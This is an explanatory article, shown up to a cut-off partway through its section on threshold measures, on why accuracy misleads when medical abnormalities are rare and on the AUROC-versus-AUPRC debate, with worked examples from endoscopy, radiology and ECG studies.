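# Evaluating medical classifiers when the abnormality is rare

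## Why does accuracy say so little when disease is rare?

A medical classifier is a program that sorts images, recordings or patient records into a few categories, most often "abnormal" and "normal". Its developers collect thousands of past cases along with doctors' diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output mostly agrees with those diagnoses. Radiologists use such programs on chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and endoscopists use them while examining the lining of the gut.

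Much of this work concerns diseases that few of the people examined have. Screening programmes invite people who feel well, and surveillance programmes call back people at raised risk, most of whom will stay healthy. A typical reason for surveillance is Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower gullet that follows long-standing acid reflux. Patients have repeated endoscopies because the condition can turn into cancer, but well under 1% of them progress to cancer in a given year, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026; CADe stands for computer-aided detection).

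This rarity makes a classifier hard to judge. Its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, can be very high even if it has never found a single case.

### From image to score to call

A classifier outputs a number. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021) trained a fairly typical classifier in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*. They cropped each chest X-ray to a square, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and fed the pixel values into DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network. Each layer of the network combines numbers from earlier layers, and the last layer produces one number for every finding on a fixed list. The list for the public ChestX-ray14 collection has fourteen findings, including hernia, oedema (fluid in the lung) and effusion (fluid around it). The sigmoid function then converts each number into a score between 0 and 1 for that finding.

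To turn the score into a positive or negative result, someone picks a decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as abnormal. In an example from *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance metrics for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), a case that scores 0.6 is positive at a threshold of 0.5 but negative at 0.7. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more abnormal cases, and lowering it does the reverse.

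The usual default threshold of 0.5 has no medical meaning. A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of disease only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 60% of the cases scoring 0.6 have the disease. Developers therefore often choose the threshold by some other rule. An accuracy figure applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, because changing the threshold changes the classifier's accuracy.

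### The four-cell table

Once a threshold is set, each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the classifier flags it and whether the patient has the disease according to the reference standard. The reference standard is the diagnosis that the testers accept as correct, such as a pathology report.

Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have the disease. The classifier flags 90% of the people who have it and 10% of those who don't.

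| | Diseased | Disease-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 990 false positives | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 8,910 true negatives | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The basic measures are all ratios of these counts. The last column below gives each measure for a classifier that labels everyone normal.

| Measure | Definition | This classifier | Calling everyone normal |
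|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Diseased people ÷ everyone | 100 / 10,000 = 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | True positives ÷ all diseased | 90 / 100 = 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | True negatives ÷ all disease-free | 8,910 / 9,900 = 90% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | True positives ÷ all flagged | 90 / 1,080 = 8.3% | undefined, as nobody is flagged |
| Accuracy | True positives and true negatives ÷ everyone | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% |

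Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 are sick, and a classifier finds 90 of them with an overall accuracy of 90%. Calling everyone healthy would find none of the sick people but would be 99% accurate, so by accuracy alone it would be better not to use the classifier.

The PPV of 8.3% is the other surprise in the table, since a test that is "90% right" on both the sick and the healthy sounds as though its alarms should usually be real. The formula shows why they are not. Of all the people tested, the share who are diseased and flagged is sensitivity times prevalence. The share who are healthy and flagged is the false-alarm rate, one minus specificity, times the healthy share of the population. PPV is the diseased part of that flagged group:

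$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

In the example, the PPV is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. Only one healthy person in ten gets a false positive, but there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, so false positives outnumber true positives by eleven to one. With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 90%, the PPV would be 90% in a group where half the people had the disease, 50% where a tenth did, and below 1% where one in a thousand did.

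Accuracy also depends on prevalence, in a less helpful way:

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+\text{specificity}\times(1-\text{prevalence})$$

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of sick and healthy people. At 1% prevalence, specificity carries 99 times the weight of sensitivity. If a classifier's sensitivity fell from 90% to zero, its accuracy would fall by only 0.9 percentage points, and raising its specificity by less than one percentage point would offset the loss.

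*RadSight* (2026), a paper on image understanding in radiology, describes a classifier this lopsided. It was right on 96.45% of negative cases but only 30.38% of positive ones. At those rates, it would find about 30 of the 100 sick people in the 10,000-person example, yet its accuracy would be 95.8%, almost six points higher than that of the classifier that finds 90 of them.

A classifier has higher accuracy than calling everyone normal exactly when more than half the people it flags have the disease, which means its PPV is above 50%. The two policies differ only on the people the classifier flags, where it gains a correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive. Its lead in accuracy is therefore the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, divided by the number of people tested. Requiring a PPV above 50% is odd for a screening test, because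 people who screen positive usually go on to a second, better test, and a programme can be well worth running even when most of them turn out to be healthy. The requirement assumes that a missed cancer and an unnecessary second test are equally bad, which few doctors would accept if asked directly.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a common alternative. It no longer rewards calling everyone normal, which scores 50% compared with the example classifier's 90%. But it still doesn't show the 990 false alarms, because healthy people enter the average only as a rate. Jaspers and colleagues raise this objection, noting that a low false-positive rate can still mean a prohibitive number of false alarms when almost everyone examined is healthy.

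### Real tools at real prevalence

The 10,000-person example is close to a real case. Autoimmune gastritis is an uncommon inflammation of the stomach that can lead to anaemia and tumours, and it looks much like ordinary gastritis through an endoscope. Researchers in China trained a classifier to tell the two apart, using about 20,000 images from six hospitals, and measured a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93% on outside data. In the editorial *Artificial intelligence for a rare disease* (2024), Mori asked what an endoscopist should do when such a tool suggests a biopsy. Mori used a prevalence of about 1%, rounded both rates to 90% and calculated a PPV of 8%.

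The tool's own specificity of 93% raises the PPV only a little, to between 11% and 12%. The prevalence of the disease in the group being tested matters far more. The researchers also ran a benchmark on 90 images, 30% of which showed autoimmune gastritis. At that prevalence, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93% would give a PPV of about 85%. An endoscopist who got to know the tool on the benchmark would learn to trust its alarms, but in the clinic roughly eight in nine of them would be false.

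Mori estimates that finding one patient requires nine extra biopsies, which is slightly too low, because a PPV of 8.3% means eleven false alarms for every true one. The larger concern in the editorial is how doctors will respond. People who look for rare things and seldom find them become less inclined to believe a positive result, a tendency that psychologists have studied in mammography. If endoscopists start to dismiss the alarms, the combined sensitivity of doctor and tool drops below the tool's own 90%.

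Klontzas and colleagues discuss a commercial program that looks for incidental pulmonary embolism, meaning blood clots in the lungs that appear on scans ordered for other reasons. The program has US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance and the European CE mark. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity is 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans contain such a clot, the program is 95% accurate, while calling every scan clear would be 97% accurate. Of the scans the program flags there, 63% are false alarms.

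These figures are not quite enough to show that a hospital should reject the program, although Klontzas and colleagues conclude that a hospital that had them would have known not to deploy it. Per thousand scans, the program finds about 28 of the 30 clots and raises about 49 false alarms. If a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm in a minute by looking at the scan again, many departments would accept that many. But if false alarms lead to further scans and to blood-thinning drugs for healthy people, as Klontzas and colleagues fear, departments would be right to refuse the program. Knowing that the program is 95% accurate doesn't help them choose. The studies behind such products don't always help either, since about half the cases in a typical submission to regulators have the disease, mainly because a realistic mix would require a far larger study. In such a test set, the embolism program's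 PPV would be 95%.

### An endoscopy classifier with 97% accuracy

Published results often leave out the four counts, but a reader can sometimes recover them. One example comes from RARE25, a 2025 competition to detect early neoplasia (early cancer, or the abnormal growth that precedes it) in endoscopic images of Barrett's oesophagus. Team SAINTS, from the University of York, adapted a general-purpose image network to the task, trained it on 80% of the public images and checked it on the other 20%. Jaspers and colleagues, who organised the competition, report that the network achieved an accuracy of 97.25%, a recall (sensitivity) of 0.6562 and a precision (PPV) of 0.7778 on the held-back images.

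The public collection has 3,095 images, 158 of them showing neoplasia. A fifth of that is 619 images, and since the team kept the proportions equal in both parts, about 32 of the 619 show neoplasia. Only one set of whole numbers then fits the three published figures:

| | Neoplasia | No neoplasia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 581 | 592 |
| Total | 32 | 587 | 619 |

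These counts are derived from the published rates and match them closely. Sensitivity is 21 of 32 (0.6562), precision is 21 of 27 (0.7778), and accuracy is 602 of 619 (97.25%). The classifier with 97% accuracy therefore missed 11 of the 32 neoplasia images, about one in three. Calling every image normal would have scored 94.8%. Finding 21 images with neoplasia, with 6 false alarms, raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

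The team also looked at a much lower threshold, a score of 0.0078, which was chosen to find at least 90% of the neoplasia. The PPV fell to 0.0890. These figures imply that the classifier found about 29 of the 32 neoplasia images and flagged close to 300 of the 587 normal ones, so its accuracy was only about 52%. Endoscopists might well reject a tool that flags half of all normal images, and they might also reject the higher threshold because it misses a third of early cancers. The two accuracy figures differ by 45 points, but they don't show that each setting has a serious fault, or what that fault is.

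Even the PPV of 78% depends on the mix of images. Neoplasia makes up about 5% of the team's validation images, but the organisers expected about 1% in routine surveillance. At 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be roughly 39% and the accuracy 98.6%, which is now lower than the 99% from calling every image normal. These two estimates are rough because the specificity estimate is based on only six false alarms.

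### Rare in the data, or missing from it

Barrett's neoplasia is a known diagnosis with few training examples. SAINTS was trained on about 126 images of it and about 2,350 normal images. With so few examples, a classifier may do poorly on a diagnosis like this, but its developers can measure how poorly by holding back some labelled cases and counting the misses.

That remedy fails for an abnormality that is absent from the training data. A network with fourteen outputs for fourteen chest findings has no output for a fifteenth. A two-way classifier will still produce a score for a case of the missing disease, but nothing in its training ties that score to the disease, so it may classify the case as normal or abnormal. If the disease is also absent from the test data, which is likely when both sets come from the same archive, it adds nothing to any of the four cells. A classifier could then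 have perfect sensitivity and specificity on the test data while its sensitivity to that disease remained unknown.

The two situations can overlap. A collection may hold many examples of a cancer but none of one unusual form of it, and Jaspers and colleagues point out that historical data may lack new or rare forms of neoplasia. Such a form may differ from the classifier's training data as much as a new disease would, even though it belongs to a known diagnosis.

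### What published studies report

This arithmetic is not new, but for a long time it had limited effect on what researchers reported. Mosquera and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on chest X-ray classifiers from 2019 and 2020, excluding work on COVID-19. In 54 of them the test set was imbalanced, defined as having less than a third of the images in the rarer class. Only 8 of the 68 papers used accuracy as their main result. Another 57 used the AUROC, the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one. Of the 54 papers with imbalanced test sets, 30 (56%) reported only metrics that the majority class dominates. The journal version of the study, *Class imbalance on medical image classification* (2024), reached the same conclusion about the field's reporting habits.

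The 56% figure counts papers that reported none of five measures: PPV, negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are disease-free), the area under the precision-recall curve, the F-score, which combines PPV with sensitivity, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which draws on all four cells. Sensitivity is not on the list, so a paper could report how many sick patients its classifier missed and still count among the 30. Negative predictive value is on the list but hardly belongs there, since at 1% prevalence calling everyone normal gives a value of 99%. The figure is best read as the share of papers that gave readers no direct measure of the false-alarm problem.

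Later reviews show that accuracy remains popular in other specialties, though they count different things and cannot show whether chest X-ray research has improved. In *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review of programs that look for a swollen optic nerve, accuracy was the most common metric, reported in 19 studies. Three studies gave predictive values. *Publicly Available Datasets for Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, also from 2025, found that 87% of diagnosis studies reported sensitivity, 71% accuracy and 58% specificity. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, notes that several evaluations used mostly healthy speakers and reported high accuracy, which came mainly from classifying those speakers correctly.

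For products on sale, the more common problem is that no figures are reported at all. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public decision summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared up to July 2023. Accuracy appeared in 4.8% of them, sensitivity in 24.0%, specificity in 22.0% and PPV in 6.2%. The devices include scanners and treatment-planning systems, for which some of these measures make no sense, so the proportions must be higher among diagnostic classifiers. The missing PPVs matter least, because a hospital can calculate its own with the formula above if it knows the sensitivity, the specificity and how common the disease is among its patients. But at least three-quarters of the summaries lacked sensitivity, specificity or both.

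## Which score best sums up how well a classifier ranks patients?

Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and accuracy all change with the threshold. To compare classifiers before a threshold has been chosen, researchers sort the test cases by score and check how close to the top the diseased ones come. They usually summarize this ranking with AUROC or AUPRC, and they have argued for more than a decade about which to use when disease is rare.

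### Drawing the two curves

For example, a test set might contain ten cases, two of them diseased, which rank second and sixth when the cases are sorted from highest score to lowest. The threshold starts above every score, so the classifier flags nobody, and then moves down past one case at a time. After each step, the counts give a new sensitivity, false-positive rate (one minus specificity) and PPV.

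| Cases flagged | Newest case | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | diseased | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 3 | healthy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | healthy | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 5 | healthy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | diseased | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 7 | healthy | 1 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
| 8 | healthy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | healthy | 1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
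| 10 | healthy | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each of the two diseased cases moves the curve up by 1/2, and each of the eight healthy cases moves it right by 1/8. AUROC is the area under the curve. Here the curve has height 0 for the first 1/8 of the horizontal axis, 0.5 for the next 3/8 and 1 for the remaining 1/2, so the AUROC is 0.688.

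Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the two diseased cases with each of the eight healthy ones makes 16 pairs. The diseased case ranked second outscores seven healthy cases and the one ranked sixth outscores four, so the diseased case scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, or 0.688. This is why AUROC equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one.

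The precision-recall curve uses the same steps but plots PPV against sensitivity. It has a sawtooth shape, since PPV falls with each healthy case and jumps with each diseased one. AUPRC is the area under it, and the usual estimate, average precision, is the mean of the PPVs at the points where a diseased case has just joined the flagged group. With $P$ diseased cases, the $k$-th of them at rank $r_k$:

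$$\text{average precision}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

For the ten cases this is the mean of 1/2 and 2/6, or 0.417. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* instead reports an "average precision" calculated by joining the points of the curve with straight lines, which would give 0.26 for the same ten cases. The difference shrinks as the number of diseased cases grows, but in a small test set it is large enough to change a conclusion.

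### Chance level and prevalence

A classifier that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its AUPRC is close to the prevalence, about 0.5 in a balanced test set and about 0.01 where one person in a hundred has the disease. This is because the people scored above any threshold are a random sample of everyone tested. The share of them who have the disease, which is the PPV, is on average the prevalence, so PPV stays near that value along the whole curve.

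Chance-level average precision is slightly higher than the prevalence, because it averages the PPV only at the ranks where a diseased case appears. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives expected values of 0.512 for a balanced set of 200 cases and 0.011 for 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence. For ten cases with two diseased, the expected value is 0.37, well above the prevalence of 0.2, so the example's 0.417 is barely better than chance.

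The rest of the precision-recall curve also changes with prevalence. Each point on the ROC curve is a pair of rates, and the PPV calculated from that pair depends on prevalence. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compared two cohorts with the same ROC curve and found an average precision of 0.918 at 50% prevalence and 0.463 at 5%. A reader who saw those two figures in separate papers would probably conclude that one classifier was much better than the other.

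Dividing the AUPRC by the prevalence gives a ratio that still depends on prevalence. *CODE-II* (2025), which describes a large collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), uses this ratio to describe an AUPRC of 0.60 as 12 times better than random for a diagnosis with 5% prevalence, but only 1.2 times better for one with 50%. The ratio can be at most 20 at 5% prevalence and 2 at 50%. For the two cohorts above, which have identical ROC curves, it is 9.3 and 1.8.

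Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried dividing AUPRC by the prevalence, subtracting the prevalence from it, and rescaling it to run from chance to perfect performance. None of these removed the dependence on prevalence, because the size of prevalence's effect varies with the shape of the classifier's curve. (Subtraction happens to work for the two cohorts above, leaving 0.418 and 0.413.) AUPRC can therefore rank classifiers on one test set, but values from datasets with different prevalence aren't comparable.

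AUROC travels better, on one condition. Richardson and colleagues showed that it stays constant when the added healthy cases resemble those already in the test set, and rises when they are easier. The ten-case ranking shows how far apart these situations can be:

| Test set | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The ten cases | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| Each healthy case joined by nine others with almost the same score | 0.688 | 0.069 |
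| Ninety very healthy people added, all scoring below everyone else | 0.974 | 0.417 |

A developer can raise a classifier's AUROC without improving the classifier by adding obviously normal cases to the test set. Richardson and colleagues reply that the higher AUROC correctly reflects an easier problem. They are right, but readers need to know who the healthy people in the test set were before they take a high AUROC as reassuring.

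### The case for AUPRC

Richardson and colleagues trace the preference for AUPRC to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look overly optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the full argument in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one point on one classifier's ROC curve, there were 500 true positives in both datasets, but 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. PPV fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve did not change.

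Saito and Rehmsmeier also built two classifiers that have the same AUROC, 0.8, but rank cases very differently. The "early" classifier spreads the scores of positive cases evenly from 0 to 1 and bunches the negatives near 0, so the top of its list has a high proportion of positives, but some positives rank far down. The "late" classifier bunches the positives near 1 and spreads the negatives evenly, so many negatives mix with the positives at the top, but few positives rank near the bottom. The two classifiers have clearly different AUPRCs. The first two rows of the next table give their areas with 10,000 negatives, and the other rows follow from the score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier used.

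| | Early classifier | Late classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | about 0.51 | about 0.23 |
| False positives at 50% sensitivity | about 630 | about 1,590 |
| False positives at 90% sensitivity | about 6,560 | about 4,380 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier took the early classifier's advantage as a point in favour of AUPRC. That is right for someone who will follow up only the top of the list, but the order reverses in the last row. A screening programme that has to find 90% of cancers would get a third fewer false alarms from the late classifier, even though its AUPRC is less than half as high. The ROC curves cross at a sensitivity of about 72%, and a programme can't learn from any single area which side of the crossing it will work on.

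Saito and Rehmsmeier then reanalysed real programs that search genomes for microRNA genes. One test set had 111 genuine genes among 13,555 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, with an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of only 0.772 but the highest AUPRC, 0.106. A biologist who can test only a handful of candidates would do better with MiRFinder. Unlike a cancer screening programme, that biologist loses little by missing most of the true cases.

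The argument has since appeared in official radiology guidance. In their 2025 recommendations for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, Klontzas and colleagues call AUPRC "far more informative" than AUROC at low prevalence and warn that AUROC can be misleadingly high because true negatives dominate. They also ask researchers to report both kinds of metric. Their explanation doesn't quite work, because adding more healthy people like those already in the sample doesn't change AUROC. The warning is still useful because few readers who see an AUROC of 0.95 will consider that false alarms may outnumber real ones.

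### Is AUROC misleading?

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) write in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, "There are no grounds to call AUROC misleading." In their view, AUROC measures only how well the scores separate people with the disease from people without it. By design, it leaves out the relative harm of misses and false alarms. They add that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a classifier is useful, whether prevalence is 1% or 50%.

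Critics object that AUPRC mixes separation with prevalence, lacks a clear interpretation and leaves out true negatives. The last objection matters most in medicine, because a true negative can spare a healthy person a biopsy, whereas a web search engine gains nothing from the irrelevant pages it leaves out. The complaint about interpretation seems a little harsh. Average precision is the mean PPV over a series of thresholds, one for each diseased case, although no clinic uses all those thresholds at once.

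The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (The Lancet Digital Health, December 2025), assesses 32 measures. It lists AUROC, but not AUPRC, as essential to report, along with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group.

Part of this dispute arises because the researchers want a score for different purposes. Saito and Rehmsmeier wanted to show how a classifier performs on a particular imbalanced population, and PPV does depend on that population. Van Calster and colleagues want to measure how well the classifier separates two groups, without the population's mix affecting the result. Neither position settles which area under the curve a developer should use to choose between two classifiers tested on the same patients, where prevalence is the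 same for both.

### Which ranking mistakes count most

That choice is the subject of the theorems that McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved. Their Theorem 1 writes both areas in terms of false-positive rates. Pick a diseased case at random, set the threshold $t$ at its score, and note the false-positive rate, $\text{FPR}(t)$. With $\pi$ for the prevalence and $\text{Flag}(t)$ for the share of all cases that the classifier flags at that threshold:

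$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{Flag}(t)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over diseased cases. The second line follows from the definition of PPV. The share of all cases that are healthy and flagged is $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)$, and dividing it by the share of all cases that are flagged gives $1-\text{PPV}$.

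In the ten-case ranking, the false-positive rates at the two diseased cases are 1/8 and 4/8. AUROC is 1 minus their mean of 0.3125, or 0.688. For AUPRC, we first divide each rate by the share of cases at or above the threshold, which is 0.2 for the diseased case in second place and 0.6 for the one in sixth. The results are 0.625 and 0.833, and their mean is 0.729. Multiplying that mean by 0.8, the share of cases that are healthy, and subtracting the product from 1 gives an AUPRC of 0.417 again.

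Apart from the constant $1-\pi$, the only difference is the division by $\text{Flag}(t)$. Near the top of the list, the classifier has flagged very few people, so the divisor is tiny and a false positive lowers the score a lot. The same error further down lowers it only slightly.

Theorem 2 applies this to single mistakes. A mistake is a pair of neighbours in the ranking in which the healthy case scores just above the diseased one, and correcting it means swapping them. Number the cases from the lowest score to the highest, let $M$ be the set of mistakes, and let $f'_i$ be the classifier after the correction of mistake $i$. For any two mistakes with $i<j$, so that $j$ is nearer the top, the theorem states:

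$$\text{AUROC}(f'_i)=\text{AUROC}(f'_j),\qquad \text{AUPRC}(f'_i)<\text{AUPRC}(f'_j)$$

The ten cases contain two such mistakes. We could fix one by moving the first diseased case from rank 2 to rank 1, and the other by moving the second diseased case from rank 6 to rank 5. Either fix raises AUROC by the same amount, because it correctly orders one more of the 16 pairs of diseased and healthy cases.

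| Ranks of the diseased cases | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 (original) | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.750 | 0.450 |

When AUPRC is computed as average precision, the theorem's strict inequality is a strong tendency with exceptions. Moving the $k$-th diseased case up one place from rank $r$ adds $k/\big(P\,r(r-1)\big)$, where $P$ is the number of diseased cases. This gain usually shrinks further down the list, because $r(r-1)$ tends to grow faster than $k$. But if the only diseased cases are at ranks 6 and 8 of ten, moving the upper one up a place raises average precision to 0.225, while moving the lower one raises it to 0.226.

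The tendency is very strong in a screening population. In the 10,000-person example, suppose the top-ranked diseased person ranks second overall and the 90th ranks 1,080th, right at the threshold. Moving the top one up one place raises average precision about 6,500 times as much as moving the 90th up one place. Yet the top one gets a follow-up test either way, while a small change around rank 1,080 determines whether someone's cancer is missed.

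McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the classifier, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUPRC for tasks such as picking a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives are much worse than misses. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where misses are worse. They also prefer AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier, though they still encourage researchers to report both.

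Their advice on screening is sound as a choice between the two, but AUROC is not tailored to screening. The part of the ranking that matters to a screening programme is around its own threshold. AUROC gives that part the same weight as the rest of the list, including people ranked too low for any programme to follow up. One remedy is to measure only part of the area under the ROC curve, and Richardson and colleagues found that the part with a false-positive rate below 10% does separate Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial areas as well, because any such cut-off implicitly brings in a judgement about harms.

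### Groups of patients with different prevalence

Theorem 3 concerns a classifier that serves two groups of patients, one of which has the disease much less often. Label the low-prevalence group $a=0$ and the other $a=1$, and suppose that the classifier is perfectly calibrated in the low-prevalence group. Let $i^*$ be the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC the most. Then:

$$\lim_{P(y=1\mid a=0)\to 0}P\big(a_{i^*}=a_{i^*+1}=1\big)=1$$

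As the disease becomes very rare in group 0, the correction that raises AUPRC the most becomes almost certain to involve two people from group 1. Calibrated scores in a group with little disease are nearly all low, so its members sit in the lower part of the ranking, where corrections add almost nothing to AUPRC. A developer who keeps choosing the version with the higher AUPRC will therefore tend to improve the classifier for the group where the disease is more common.

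McDermott and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. In one experiment, they corrected the single mistake whose correction most raised the chosen metric, and repeated this for 50 steps. In the other, they randomly reshuffled the scores 15 times at each step, moving cases by up to three places, and kept the reshuffling that did best on the chosen metric. Both experiments used 20 random datasets. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups together, while selecting by AUPRC favoured the group with more disease. In the reshuffling experiment, selecting by AUPRC also lowered the AUROC of the group with less disease. However, the datasets were tiny. The reshuffling runs had 100 people per group, so the group with less disease had only about one diseased person.

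The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained standard decision-tree models on four public datasets, only one of which is medical (MIMIC, an intensive-care collection). They checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to have a wider AUROC gap between the sexes and between racial groups than models with a high overall AUROC. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but where prevalence differed more, a high AUPRC was associated with a wider gap in favour of the higher-prevalence group. This effect grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905). However, the correlation is based on eight points, one for each combination of dataset and attribute, and the prevalence ratios between groups were all far below the fivefold difference in the artificial data.

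The mathematics shows the effect in an extreme case, and the experiments suggest that it fades when groups are alike. A hospital therefore can't conclude that selecting models by AUPRC has harmed any particular group of its patients. But it has good reason to check, because developers do select models this way. For example, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes choosing the final classifier by its AUPRC on the validation data because many abnormalities are rare.

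### What researchers do now

The arguments of 2024 have not ended the disagreement. McDermott and colleagues had found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited nothing for the claim. Of the 257 that cited a source, 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, still call AUROC deceptive under severe imbalance because many false positives can be a small fraction of the healthy cases. This is essentially the argument made in 2006.

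Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, also argue that AUROC alone is not enough, using clinical data. They predicted two outcomes, death and the need for kidney replacement therapy, and tried several ways of rebalancing the data. The rebalanced models found more of the patients with the rarer outcome but had lower PPV, and AUROC hardly changed. This result supports their conclusion but gives little reason to prefer AUPRC. If rebalancing mainly raises everyone's score, more patients cross the threshold but their order stays the same, so any measure of the ranking, including AUPRC, stays the same too.

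Two other 2026 papers with severely imbalanced data chose different metrics. *RadSight* uses AUROC instead of accuracy as its main measure for detecting abnormalities. Its smaller model averaged 0.811 across 82 diseases, against 0.704 for the best competing model. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, chose average precision because it is more demanding under imbalance and depends most on the top of the ranking, where a screening tool would operate. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome is a heart condition, present from birth, in which an extra electrical pathway can cause dangerous rhythms. Its signs on an ECG are subtle, and only 142 of the study's 66,951 recordings were labeled with it.

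Both choices are defensible. Averaging over 82 diseases requires a measure with the same chance level for each, and AUPRC fails this requirement because its chance level depends on prevalence, while AUROC's does not. Altman compared seven ways of representing the signal on a single collection of recordings, so prevalence was the same for all of them. Altman also warns against comparing average precision across collections. Prevalence can differ between them, as it did between the study's own two sources (0.32% and 0.16%).

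Altman also reports AUROC, and the two scores together are more informative than either alone. On 6,713 held-back recordings, 14 of them positive, the final system had an AUROC of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595. By Theorem 1, this AUROC means that, on average, 5% of the negative recordings, or about 335, ranked above a positive one. If all 14 positives had been that far down, average precision would have been about 0.02. Many of them must therefore have ranked very near the top and a few much lower, and someone planning to use the system would want to look at those few. With only 14 positives, one or two recordings could shift both scores considerably.

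### What a clinic still needs to know

A clinic needs a threshold to act on a ranking, and neither area provides one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but a doctor relying on those probabilities would then send nobody for treatment. Jaspers and colleagues add that neither area shows how much work false alarms create, and that neither is better in every imbalanced setting.

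AUROC and AUPRC don't show what share of alarms are real at a particular threshold. In the 10,000-person example, the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If the scores of healthy and diseased people follow two bell curves of equal width, this implies an AUROC of about 0.965 and, at 1% prevalence, an AUPRC of about 0.50. At the threshold that finds 90 of the 100 sick people, one alarm in twelve is real, so an AUPRC of 0.50 should not be read as meaning that half the alarms are real. To reach that share, the clinic would have to raise the threshold until the classifier missed about 50 of the sick people.

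## How should performance be judged at the threshold used in the clinic?

A clinic uses a classifier at one threshold, and the people it flags go on to a biopsy, a scan or a second reading. Several measures summarize the four-cell table at that threshold in a single number. When the disease is rare, these numbers can differ so much that the same classifier looks excellent on one measure and poor on another.

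### Five measures at one threshold

Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which simplifies to:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

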